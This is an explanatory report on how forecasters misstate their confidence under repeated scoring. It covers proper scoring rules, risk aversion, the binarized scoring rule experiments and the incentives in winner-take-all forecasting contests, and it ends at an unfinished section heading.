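# Gaming of stated confidence when forecasts are scored repeatedly

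## Beliefs, stated confidence and how forecasts are scored

Gaming of stated confidence occurs when a forecaster reports a probability they do not believe because it brings a better reward. It can arise wherever forecasts are scored repeatedly, including in weather services, forecasting tournaments, public platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, and the training of language models to predict events. The people who run these schemes usually want to know what forecasters think, but forecasters choose their numbers knowing what reward they may bring. Whether those numbers still match the forecasters' real opinions depends on the kind of reward.

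A forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and has to announce a figure. The belief is private, but the stated confidence, or report, is public and may differ from it. The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The reward is whatever the forecaster gains from forecasting, such as money, a place in a ranking, or the attention of people who need the forecast. It may depend on both the report and the outcome or on the report alone, and rewards of the second kind cause more problems.

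Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that verification schemes drove forecasters to "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. Jolliffe, in *Playing the score*, compares two maxims that Murphy and Epstein printed in 1967. The first is that a meteorologist should not hedge and should state true beliefs. The second, which goes back to a 1952 panel discussion, is that a meteorologist facing a scoring system can and should be expected to hedge for the best possible score. The two agree only if hedging cannot improve the score.

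In this literature, "hedging" covers any gap between a forecaster's judgement and forecast, whereas in ordinary speech it means playing safe. The meteorologist Laurie Wilson gives the example of a forecaster who believes 50% but issues 20% to get a better score. It is clearer to keep "hedging" for reports that lie nearer 50%, or nearer other people's reports, than the belief does, and to call a move towards 0 or 100%, as in Wilson's example, "extremising".

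### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Informativeness, a separate quality, is how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that do not.

Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. Ann says 50% every day. Ben says 80% on five of the days, and it rains on four of them. He says 20% on the other five, and it rains on one. Cara has the same information as Ben but says 100% where he says 80% and 0% where he says 20%. Ann is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Ben is calibrated and informative. Cara separates wet days from dry ones as well as Ben does, but she is not calibrated, because one of the five days on which she said 100% stayed dry.

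*Calibeating* gives a starker example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, another says 50% every day, and both count as well calibrated. Brier had already pointed out in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often the forecaster gave probabilities away from the middle of the scale.

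As Cara's example shows, extreme numbers don't prove that a forecaster has information either. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the concentration of the forecasts "sharpness", which depends only on the forecasts themselves. A forecaster can increase sharpness just by exaggerating, but needs knowledge of the weather to make informative forecasts.

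### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a report and an outcome into a number. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the report r and the outcome x:

(r − x)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. Over the ten days above, Ben averages 0.16, Cara 0.20 and Ann 0.25, so the score rewards information but still penalizes Cara for overstating hers. Brier's own formula added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score. On that scale, ten real forecasts in his paper scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time, the actual frequency of rain in the set, would have scored 0.42. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, reverse the score to 1 − (r − x)², so that higher is better.

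The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened:

ln r if the event happens, ln(1 − r) if it does not

It is zero at best, and minus infinity for a forecaster who gave no chance at all to the thing that occurred.

Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score, calculated from her own belief, only by reporting that belief. A rule is merely proper if some other report can tie with the belief but none can beat it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and McCarthy, in 1956, with the first clear statement of the general condition. There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and different rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters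 differently, even with unlimited data.

A score can easily stop being proper. Weather services often divide the Brier score by the score of a reference forecast to show skill relative to a baseline. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that if the baseline is the frequency of the event in the same sample, the resulting skill score is proper only in the limit of a very large sample.

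### What a misreport costs

Write p for the belief and p + d for the report. With probability p it rains, and the gap is 1 − p − d. With probability 1 − p it stays dry, and the gap is p + d. The expected Brier loss is therefore

p(1 − p − d)² + (1 − p)(p + d)² = p(1 − p) + d²

The terms linear in d cancel, leaving an expected loss of p(1 − p) + d². The first term is the uncertainty that no report can remove, and the second is the loss added by misreporting. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, derives the same squared distance. The forecaster who believes 70% has an expected loss of 0.21 when reporting 70% and 0.22 when reporting 80%.

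A linear score is 1 minus the unsquared gap between the report and the outcome, which for a yes-or-no event is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery note its "intuitive appeal" but rule it out. With a belief of 70%, the expected linear score of a report r is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1. Mitchell and Ferro show in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that any belief above one half makes 100% the best report, any belief below it makes 0% the best, and at exactly one half every report has the same expected score. If a service paid by this score, forecasters who maximised their expected pay would report only certainties, and the service could not tell a belief of 55% from one of 95%.

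The table gives the expected score for a belief of 70%, with higher numbers better in every column.

| Report | Linear score | Brier score (as 1 minus the squared gap) | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.58 | **0.79** | **−0.611** |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.765 |
| 100% | **0.70** | 0.70 | minus infinity |

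In the two proper columns, the expected score is best when the forecaster reports their true belief, but it changes little near that point. The first ten points of exaggeration worsen the expected Brier score by 0.01, and the next ten worsen it by a further 0.03. The logarithmic score penalises extreme exaggeration much more heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who believes 80% and is scored on a rescaled logarithmic score. The forecaster expects +28 points for reporting 80%, +21 for 90% and −34 for 99%. The seven points lost by reporting 90% are few compared with the gap between the two scores the honest report can receive, +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

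Small misreports lower the expected score only slightly, so a modest outside reward can outweigh the loss. Suppose a client pays the forecaster $10 times the Brier score in its higher-is-better form. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect $7.90 from reporting 70% and $7.80 from reporting 80%. If sounding surer brings attention or repeat business worth more than ten cents to the forecaster, 80% is the better report. If each unit of added confidence brings an outside reward worth b units of score, a forecaster who exaggerates by d gains bd and loses d², so the best exaggeration is d = b/2, as long as the report stays below 100%. At two cents per percentage point, the forecaster in the example goes from 70% to exactly 80%. Doubling the pay for accuracy halves the exaggeration. No finite payment removes it, because the outside reward for a small enough exaggeration always exceeds the expected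 loss in score.

Forecasters cannot easily learn from experience that a small exaggeration worsens their score. If a forecaster rightly believes the chance of rain is 70% but reports 80%, the exaggerated report scores better whenever it rains, which is seven days out of ten. It loses more on the other three days, so the score is worse by 0.01 on average. That difference is so small compared with the day-to-day swings that it takes about 340 independent forecasts of this kind before it is two standard errors from zero. Brier wrote that a little practice with his score would soon convince a forecaster that unjustified zeros and ones fool nobody but himself. This is fair for zeros and ones but optimistic for a steady ten-point exaggeration, and his argument also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score.

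### Goodhart's law and proxy capture

Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart's original claim was narrower than the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His example was the British money supply, which had moved fairly steadily with prices and economic activity until the authorities tried to use it to control them. Davies adds that many targets remain good measures. For example, a thermostat controls room temperature, which is still a good measure of how warm the room is.

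The narrower version of Goodhart's law fits forecasting better than the popular one. Stated confidence is useful because it normally moves with belief, and belief with the evidence. A reward that depends on the stated number puts pressure on that relationship. The popular version would rule out proper and linear scores alike because both are targets, but a forecaster who pursues only a proper score ends up reporting their actual belief.

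In this report, "proxy capture" means a failure in which a forecaster chooses a stated confidence for the reward attached to it, so that it stops tracking belief or accuracy. The term is not an established one. Most of the relevant research appears under other names, including hedging, gaming, strategic misreporting and incentive compatibility (a mechanism is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is a forecaster's best strategy).

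### Why a record of forecasts cannot settle the matter

Suppose that events a forecaster gives an 80% chance happen 70% of the time. The forecaster may have believed 80% each time and been overconfident, or may have correctly believed 70% and reported 80% because there was an advantage in doing so. The record of reports and outcomes would be the same in both cases.

Brier's paper reports a series of 85 rain forecasts in which rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. That advice assumes the forecaster believed the probabilities he stated. He may well have, but the results would be the same if he had privately thought the chance of rain was 50% and stated a higher number to sound decisive.

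More elaborate statistics have the same limitation. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post by a Metaculus employee, proposes comparing a forecaster's actual Brier score with the score she would expect if her reports were the true probabilities. If she reports 80% for events that happen 70% of the time, the expected score is 0.16 and the actual score averages 0.22. The gap shows that her reports are overconfident, but not why. A forecaster can also game the comparison by always saying 50%, which makes both scores 0.25 and her forecasts look faultless.

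*AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, divides the error more usefully into an "information gap" and a "reporting gap". The information gap arises because the forecaster did not gather all the evidence available at the time. The reporting gap is the difference between the probability that the gathered evidence supports and the probability reported. It still covers both misjudging the evidence and judging it well but reporting a different probability, and only the second is proxy capture.

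To tell whether a forecast states what the forecaster believes, one needs either a private measure of belief or a change of incentive. Private measures are rarely available in the field, but Witkowski and colleagues quote one case, the winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, which gave prizes to the top five. He explained that he had built one model of each team's chance of winning and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. If he had published only his entry, nobody could have known whether an odd-looking number in it was a mistake or deliberate.

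Changing the incentive can show that forecasters are misreporting their beliefs, without access to anyone's private model. If the same forecasters, with the same evidence, report 80% under one reward and 70% under another, at least one number is not their belief. This holds only if their effort also stays the same, because better pay for accuracy may make people think harder and change their beliefs.

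### The rewards in question

Rewarding each forecast with a proper score encourages forecasters to report what they believe, provided they care only about their expected score. A prize for the top scorers makes the chance of finishing first matter more than the expected score, which can favour extremising, or reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the forecaster believes. A calibration score measures how well reported probabilities match observed frequencies over many forecasts, and a forecaster may be able to improve the match without knowing anything more about the events. Listeners often choose whom to follow before the outcome is known, so forecasters can gain influence by sounding worth following. When forecasters are weighted in a combined forecast, or stake money or tokens, today's report affects how much influence or funds they have later. Under any of these schemes, if outcomes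 arrive rarely, late or never, the part of the reward that depends on being right shrinks, while the part that depends on the stated number does not.

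## Misreporting when every forecast is paid by a proper score

When a client pays forecasters by a proper score, honest reporting is the best strategy only for those who care about their average payment and not about how much it varies between forecasts. Many people do care about the variation. Economists have designed a payment scheme under which the variation should not matter, but in experiments people still shift their reports towards 50%, and they do so more when they know exactly how the scheme works.

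### Risk aversion under a quadratic payment

Suppose a client pays $8 times the Brier score, in the form where higher is better, which economists call a quadratic scoring rule. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 80% and says so gets $7.68 if it rains and $2.88 if it stays dry, an average of $6.72. Reporting 70% brings $7.28 or $4.08, an average of $6.64. The lower report reduces expected pay by only eight cents and narrows the gap between the two payments from $4.80 to $3.20, so a forecaster who dislikes risk may well prefer it.

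Write p for the belief, r for the report, A for the payment if it rains and B for the payment if it stays dry. Raising r slightly increases A in proportion to 1 − r and reduces B in proportion to r. At the best report these two effects cancel, once the forecaster has weighted them by their probabilities and by the value of the money:

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(A)/u′(B)

Here u′ is the value the forecaster puts on one more cent at that level of payment. A risk-neutral forecaster values every cent equally, so the last ratio is 1 and r equals p. A risk-averse forecaster values an extra cent less the larger the payment already is. If the belief is above 50%, A is the larger payment, so the ratio falls below 1 and the best report lies between 50% and the belief. For a forecaster whose utility is the square root of the payment, a belief of 80% gives a best report of about 74%. For beliefs below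 50%, the best report is likewise closer to 50% than the belief is. At a belief of exactly 50%, the best report is also 50%, because the two payments are equal.

This forecaster gains from misreporting because she values a steadier income more than the few cents she gives up. The client could work out from her reported 74% that she believes 80%, but only by knowing how much she dislikes risk.

### Paying in chances of a prize

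*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposed paying forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize. Each forecast has its own draw, so forecasters don't compete with each other. With a prize of $8, the rule works as follows.

1. The forecaster reports 80%.
2. The event happens or it doesn't, and the experimenter works out the squared gap between report and outcome, which is 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if not.
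3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The forecaster wins $8 if the squared gap is smaller than the number drawn, and otherwise wins nothing.

The draw has a 96% chance of exceeding 0.04 and a 36% chance of exceeding 0.64. A forecaster who believes and reports 80% therefore has an overall chance of 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36%, or 84%, which is higher than any other report would give.

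| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it does not | Overall chance for a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | **84%** |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Risk aversion does not affect the forecaster's report because there are only two possible results, $8 and nothing. A higher chance of the $8 is better for the forecaster, however quickly the value of each extra dollar falls. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, the working paper that preceded the article, Hossain and Okui (2009) proved that the result also holds for many people who do not maximise expected utility, as long as they prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. It even holds under prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and value gains and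 losses differently, provided that losing the draw does not feel like a gain.

The binarized rule does not help if the forecaster has some other stake in the event. Suppose a farmer believes the chance of rain is 80%, and $8 is worth twice as much to her in a drought. Her best report under the rule is 67%, because it raises her chance of winning if it doesn't rain, when she needs the money more. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that the binarized rule requires that the value of the prize not depend on the outcome, and that ordinary money payments also require risk neutrality. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can correct for such a stake unless the experimenter knows the forecaster's utility function completely.

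Hossain and Okui tested the binarized rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students knew how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue or black and reported the chance that a draw would give a particular colour. Each made one paid report under this rule and one under the quadratic rule. The mean squared distance from the true probability was 106 under the binarized rule and 170 under the quadratic rule, which corresponds to typical errors of about 10 and 13 percentage points. The 8-point improvement reported in the working paper is the square root of the difference between the two means, not the difference between the typical errors. Students who were more risk-averse in an earlier task gave reports closer to 50% under the quadratic rule, but not under the binarized one.

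That is what the theory predicts, and the binarized rule soon became the standard choice in experimental economics. But in the same data, reports under the binarized rule were not fully truthful either. When Hossain and Okui regressed reports on true probabilities, the slope was 0.84 under the quadratic rule and 0.92 under the binarized rule, which is closer to the slope of 1 that truthful reports would give. A statistical test still rejected the hypothesis that binarized reports matched the true probabilities on average.

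### What people do when they know the odds

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, compared reports directly with the truth by asking undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh for a probability shown on their screens. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked one of two urns, and students were told that the chance of the red urn was 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in ten. They then reported how likely the red urn was, with an $8 prize under the binarized rule. They made two more guesses after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. The first guess needs no calculation, so a student who reports anything other than the stated chance has either misunderstood or decided to report something else. Danz and colleagues call any such answer a false report.

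About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. The prize and the rule were always the same, and only the information about the payment changed. In every version, students read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. Students in the Information treatment also read how the draw worked, saw on screen their chances of winning for any report they were considering, and learned after each round what chance they had earned.

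In that treatment, 41.5% of first guesses were false, and the rate did not fall over the ten rounds. Only 15% of students reported the stated chance every time. *Belief Elicitation*, the 2020 working paper by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, had given the same 15% and an error rate above 40%, so the main result did not change before publication. When the stated chance was 50%, a quarter of reports were false, but at the uneven chances (20, 30, 70 and 80%) more than half were. False reports missed the stated chance by 17 points on average.

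| Treatment | What students learned about the payment | False, all rounds | False, uneven chances | Of which towards 50% | Of which towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | The same, plus a tool for working out the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Description | How the draw works, but no chances | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
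| No information | Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | As in No information, plus the chance earned after each round | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | The same, after eight rounds of experience | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

The last two columns give shares of all reports made when the true chance was not 50%. The false reports not counted in those columns were on the opposite side of 50% from the true chance.

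In the No information treatment, students knew only that accuracy paid best. They reported the stated chance about four times in five, so the task itself had not confused most of them. Showing students the actual incentives, in the Information treatment, roughly doubled the rate of false reports and raised the share of reports that moved towards 50% from 5.8% to 28.3%. The evidence for a pull to the middle is weaker within the Information treatment alone, where the difference between moves towards 50% and moves towards the nearer extreme was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.058).

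Risk aversion does not explain the false reports. In theory it is irrelevant under the binarized rule, and the students' attitudes to risk, measured afterwards, did not predict who misreported. Difficulty with the arithmetic seems to be part of the cause. Students had to weight two chances and add them to find their overall chance of winning, and those who had a calculator for this made fewer false reports. Danz and colleagues estimate that when the chances were uneven, about 38% of false reports came from the task itself, 25% from failing to combine the two chances, and 37% from something else about the incentives. They describe this split as rough, and it assumes that the calculator removed every difficulty with the arithmetic.

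The students' comments help explain the rest. Several had noticed that a report of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn comes up. One believed that keeping both chances at 75% was "my best chance of making the most money", which is wrong at every stated chance except 50%. Another said they made the same choice because they disliked risk. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% raises the chance of winning in the less likely case by 15 percentage points and lowers it in the more likely case by only 5. A student who doesn't weight those figures by 20% and 80% will wrongly think the change improves their overall chance of winning.

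The same effect was smaller in the second and third guesses, which required students to update on the balls they had seen. When the correct answer was fairly far from 50%, 11.6% of reports in the Information treatment were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% with no information.

### Choosing among the bare incentives

Danz and colleagues proposed that a mechanism should be incentive-compatible in behaviour as well as in theory, and they set two conditions they regard as weak. First, telling people about the incentives should make truthful reports more common. Second, when people face the incentives without being asked about their beliefs, most should choose the option that is best for them in theory. The binarized rule fails the first condition in the experiments above.

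To test the second, they offered 162 people a choice of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue. Each pair had the same chances of winning as one of the possible reports under the binarized rule (0 to 100% in steps of ten). The participants did not have to report a belief, and they knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% in one choice and 30% in another. At 20%, half of them (50.6%) chose a pair nearer the middle than the one with the highest chance of winning and 19.8% chose a more extreme pair, so fewer than a third can have chosen the best pair. At 30%, the figures were 38.3% and 18.5%.

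People shown only the prizes and the odds still tended to choose toward the middle, so it is hard to attribute the misreporting to the wording of the question or a reluctance to state strong opinions. Unlike students in the main experiment, they had no hint about which pair was best, which made their choices more scattered.

Rees-Jones uses the term differently in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (2024). There it is an assumption that people pursue their incentives, subject to the mistakes a researcher has modelled. Danz and colleagues use it for a property that a mechanism may or may not have.

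### When the belief is private

When the answer is on the screen, it is clear what a student should report. But forecasters usually have opinions that no experimenter can check, and the pull towards 50% could be weaker when people have had to think. To test this, Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Participants add numbers against the clock, then say how likely they are to have come first in a group of four. Only half of them saw the exact incentives of the binarized rule.

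Without the information, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did, as the authors expected from the original experiment. With it, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The men had started further from the middle, so a pull towards the middle moved them more. A researcher who had run only the version with the information would have concluded that men and women were equally confident. This is weaker evidence than the result with known chances, because the two groups had only 74 and 68 people and the 11-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 8.

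### Replications

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data for the Institute for Replication in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*. They confirmed the bias towards the centre and found that it persisted when they changed the analysis. This supports the original statistical analysis, but the report adds no new participants.

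Lehmann (2025) sought to test the finding on a new sample in *Replication*, a study he registered at the Technical University in Freiberg and ran in October 2025. Participants were to make five predictions about the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate, with or without information about the binarized rule, and then choose among the bare incentives. Lehmann hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference but got eight, and the registry entry of November 2025 lists no results or paper. Eight people split between two treatments were too few to confirm or overturn the finding, which still rests mainly on the original team's samples.

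An online comparison of ways to elicit beliefs, summarised in the blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, offers some outside support. The binarized rule did badly among participants at every level of numerical skill. Asking people what they thought, with no payment for accuracy, worked about as well as the paid methods or better. By contrast, earlier studies cited by Danz and colleagues found that payment by a proper score produced better reports than no payment. Online participants working quickly for small sums may respond differently from students in a laboratory, and payment may matter more when forming the belief takes effort.

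### Whether to explain the incentives

There are still reasons to use the binarized rule. It did better than the quadratic rule in Hossain and Okui's experiment, and returning to the quadratic rule would not solve the problem. When Danz and colleagues ran their comparison on that rule, information about the incentives raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. Under the binarized rule, an experimenter can also truthfully tell participants that accurate reports give them the best chance of the prize, whatever their attitude to risk. People who are told only that mostly report what they know. The Description treatment suggests that the experimenter can also explain how the draw works, as long as participants don't see the resulting chances.

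Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this solution because an incentive is meant to push people towards the truth, and this one works best when they can't see it. It is also unclear whether the prize has any effect, since students with no information may simply have been following an instruction to be accurate. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) go further in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a review of experiments across several kinds of mechanism, and conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

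Keeping the payment rule hidden would be even harder where people are scored repeatedly. Students in the Feedback treatment were given no details of the payment at first and learned about it only from the chances of winning they had earned. Within four rounds, they were making false reports as often as students who had been given all the details from the start. Forecasters on public platforms see far more scores than that and can usually read the formula.

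Danz and colleagues instead favour asking for less information. An experimenter can ask which outcome is most likely and pay for a correct answer, or ask only whether a belief lies above a threshold that matters for the decision. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* describes a 2024 experiment that followed this advice and paid subjects if their guess fell within a small interval around the correct value, because subjects could easily see that honesty was in their interest. Such questions suit a researcher who needs a rough measure, but they are less useful to a weather service, which needs the probability itself.

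### A mistake without a gain

Most of the distortion that information produced made reports more cautious. Danz and colleagues fitted a simple model in which each report is a mixture of the true probability and a central value. They estimated the weight on the central value at 29% for stated chances of 20% and 80%, and at 15% for 30% and 70%. If the central value is 50%, a belief of 80% is reported as about 71% on average and a belief of 70% as about 67%, so the reports differ by less than half as much as the beliefs.

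The Feedback treatment is an exception, because most of the increase in false reports at the uneven chances was towards the nearer extreme. Between the first two rounds and the last two, moves towards that extreme rose from 15.4% to 27.5% of reports at the uneven chances, while moves towards 50% rose from 3.1% to 8.7%. Danz and colleagues still count the treatment as further evidence of a bias towards the centre, because false reports became more common at the uneven chances than at 50%. The students learned about the payment one result at a time, and may have drawn the wrong lesson when a bold report gave them a high chance of winning. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that people who misunderstand a proper score will always move their reports towards 50%.

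Misreporting in either direction lowered the students' chance of winning. With a squared penalty, an average miss of 17 points reduces that chance by at least 2.8 percentage points, or about 22 cents of an $8 prize. Some students may have accepted a lower overall chance in order to have similar chances whichever urn came up, but for many others misunderstanding seems more likely. In the Information treatment, 70% said afterwards that they had always reported their most accurate guess, although only 15% had reported the stated chance every time.

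These students often chose their numbers with the prize in mind, which is the first half of proxy capture. But their misreporting lowered their chances of winning it, whereas a risk-averse forecaster who misreports under a quadratic payment gets a steadier income. Better teaching could in principle correct the students' kind of misreporting, but it would only make a forecaster who profits from misreporting better at it.

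## Misreporting when only the top scorers win

Most forecasting contests score every entry by a proper scoring rule but give prizes only to the highest scorers. Witkowski and colleagues explain that organisers like this arrangement because one large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and costs less to administer. But a contestant who wants the prize can sometimes raise her chance of finishing first by submitting a forecast that lowers her expected score.

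### One event and one prize

In the simplest example from Witkowski and colleagues, two people forecast one event and the higher score wins. Dora believes the event has an 80% chance, and Emil believes 90%. If both are honest, Emil wins if the event happens, because his report is closer to 1. Dora wins only if it doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, and her chance of winning rises to 80%. Reporting 91% worsens her expected Brier score by only about 0.01.

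Emil can raise his report in response. If a coin toss settles ties, both may end up reporting 100%. Neither then gains by reporting less, since a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen. The organiser receives two forecasts of 100% from people who believe 80% and 90%. A different proper score wouldn't help, because with a single event every strictly proper score ranks the higher report first if the event happens and the lower report first if it doesn't.

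*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), which studies both forecasting contests and elections in which candidates choose their political positions, finds misreporting even when all the forecasters share one belief and know that they share it. Suppose three people all believe an event is 70% likely. If all three report 70%, they tie, and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one reports 71% while the others report 70%, that person wins whenever the event happens, which they all believe is 70% likely.

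A forecaster gains by reporting a value just to one side of the rivals' forecasts, where the outcome is more likely to fall. For probabilities this usually means extremising, but for quantities it may not. Witkowski and colleagues imagine three people predicting a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them moves to just below 0.5 and the others stay, that person wins almost half the time, but moving all the way to 0 would reduce this to a quarter.

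When only the top scorer wins, the best forecaster can have no chance of winning with an honest report. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true chance of an event is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob reports 90% and Charlie reports 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice never wins. If she instead reports above 90% or below 10%, she wins half the time.

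### When the score still counts for something

Few contestants care only about winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler's *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) models two forecasters with noisy evidence about a single event. Each values both a payment based on a proper score and a bonus for having the better score. The bonus may be a prize or just the satisfaction of coming first, and a parameter sets how much it matters. According to Witkowski and colleagues' summary of the result, forecasters who are trying to win typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

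A simplified case shows how the mixture works. Suppose Dora knows nothing about her rival's report and thinks every number from 0 to 100% is equally likely, whatever the outcome. Write p for her belief and r for her report. If the event happens, she wins when the rival's report is below hers, which has probability r. If it doesn't, she wins when the rival's report is above hers, which has probability 1 − r. Her overall chance of winning is

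pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

This is the expected linear score, the improper rule under which any belief above 50% makes 100% the best report. The organiser scores by the Brier rule, but ranking the scores has given Dora the incentives of the linear one. If she puts weight w on winning and 1 − w on her Brier score, her best report is

r = p + w(2p − 1) / (2(1 − w))

as long as that stays below 100%. With a belief of 80%, a weight of a quarter on winning moves her report to 90%, and a weight of 40% moves it to 100%.

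### Why a fixed rule cannot make honesty strictly best

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest for yes-or-no events can be strictly incentive-compatible, however it compares scores. A contest is deterministic if the reports and outcomes alone determine who wins.

The proof is a counting argument. With one event and the other contestants' reports held fixed, each report Dora could make wins in one of four sets of circumstances: never, only if the event happens, only if it doesn't, or always. She has infinitely many possible reports, so at least two of them must win in the same circumstances. If she believes one of those two numbers, she does equally well by reporting the other. With m events there are 2^m possible combinations of outcomes, and so 2^(2^m) possible sets of winning circumstances. The same argument applies because this number is still finite.

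This theorem shows that honesty cannot always be the only best report, but it doesn't imply that lying always helps. For example, if an organiser gave the prize to the same person every time, nobody would have a reason to lie or to be accurate. The proof also assumes that a contestant knows what the others will report, so a deterministic contest could still make honesty the best choice for people who are unsure of their rivals' reports.

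### A lottery that makes honesty pay

To counter these incentives, Lichtendahl and Winkler proposed encouraging cooperation among forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues kept the competition but made the choice of winner partly random. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF) works as follows for Dora and Emil.

1. Dora reports 80% and Emil reports 90%.
2. The organiser waits for the outcome and works out the Brier scores, with higher numbers better. If the event happens, Dora has 0.96 and Emil 0.99. If it doesn't, she has 0.36 and he has 0.19.
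3. Each starts with a 50% chance of the prize. The organiser adds half the difference between a contestant's own score and the rival's. Dora's chance becomes 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't.
4. The organiser draws the winner using those chances.

With n contestants, each one's chance is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The table gives Dora's chance of winning, by her own belief of 80%, when Emil reports 90%.

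| Dora's report | Highest score wins | ELF, if the event happens | ELF, if it does not | ELF overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 46.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 48.5% | 58.5% | **50.5%** |
| 90% | 50% (tie) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 95% | **80%** | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |
| 100% | **80%** | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% |

Dora cannot affect Emil's score, and the formula only subtracts it from hers. She therefore has the best chance of the prize if she maximises her own expected Brier score, which means reporting 80%. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, as under Hossain and Okui's binarized rule.

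The subtraction is essential. Witkowski and colleagues show that forecasters can again gain by misreporting if the organiser instead gives each contestant a chance of winning in proportion to her score. For example, a forecaster who believes 50% and faces a rival who always reports 100% wins 71% of the time if she is honest and 74% if she reports 80%. In some earlier schemes, honesty was the best strategy only for forecasters who thought their rivals' reports contained no information. In one such scheme, other contestants' reports set the size of a forecaster's score. An expert who believes 80% and expects those reports to lean towards the truth does best by reporting 84%.

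ELF's drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. If the true chance is 80%, Dora's forecast is perfect, but she still wins only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for two forecasters and one event, no honest mechanism can do better if it treats contestants alike, responds smoothly to their reports and never favours the less accurate one. Under similar conditions, no honest mechanism can reward accuracy as measured by the logarithmic score, because that score has no lower limit.

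The incentive to be honest is also weak. A ten-point exaggeration lowers Dora's chance of winning by half a percentage point. In a field of 100, it would lower her chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth about $1 if the prize is $10,000. Any outside benefit from sounding confident could easily outweigh that.

### Lotteries over many events

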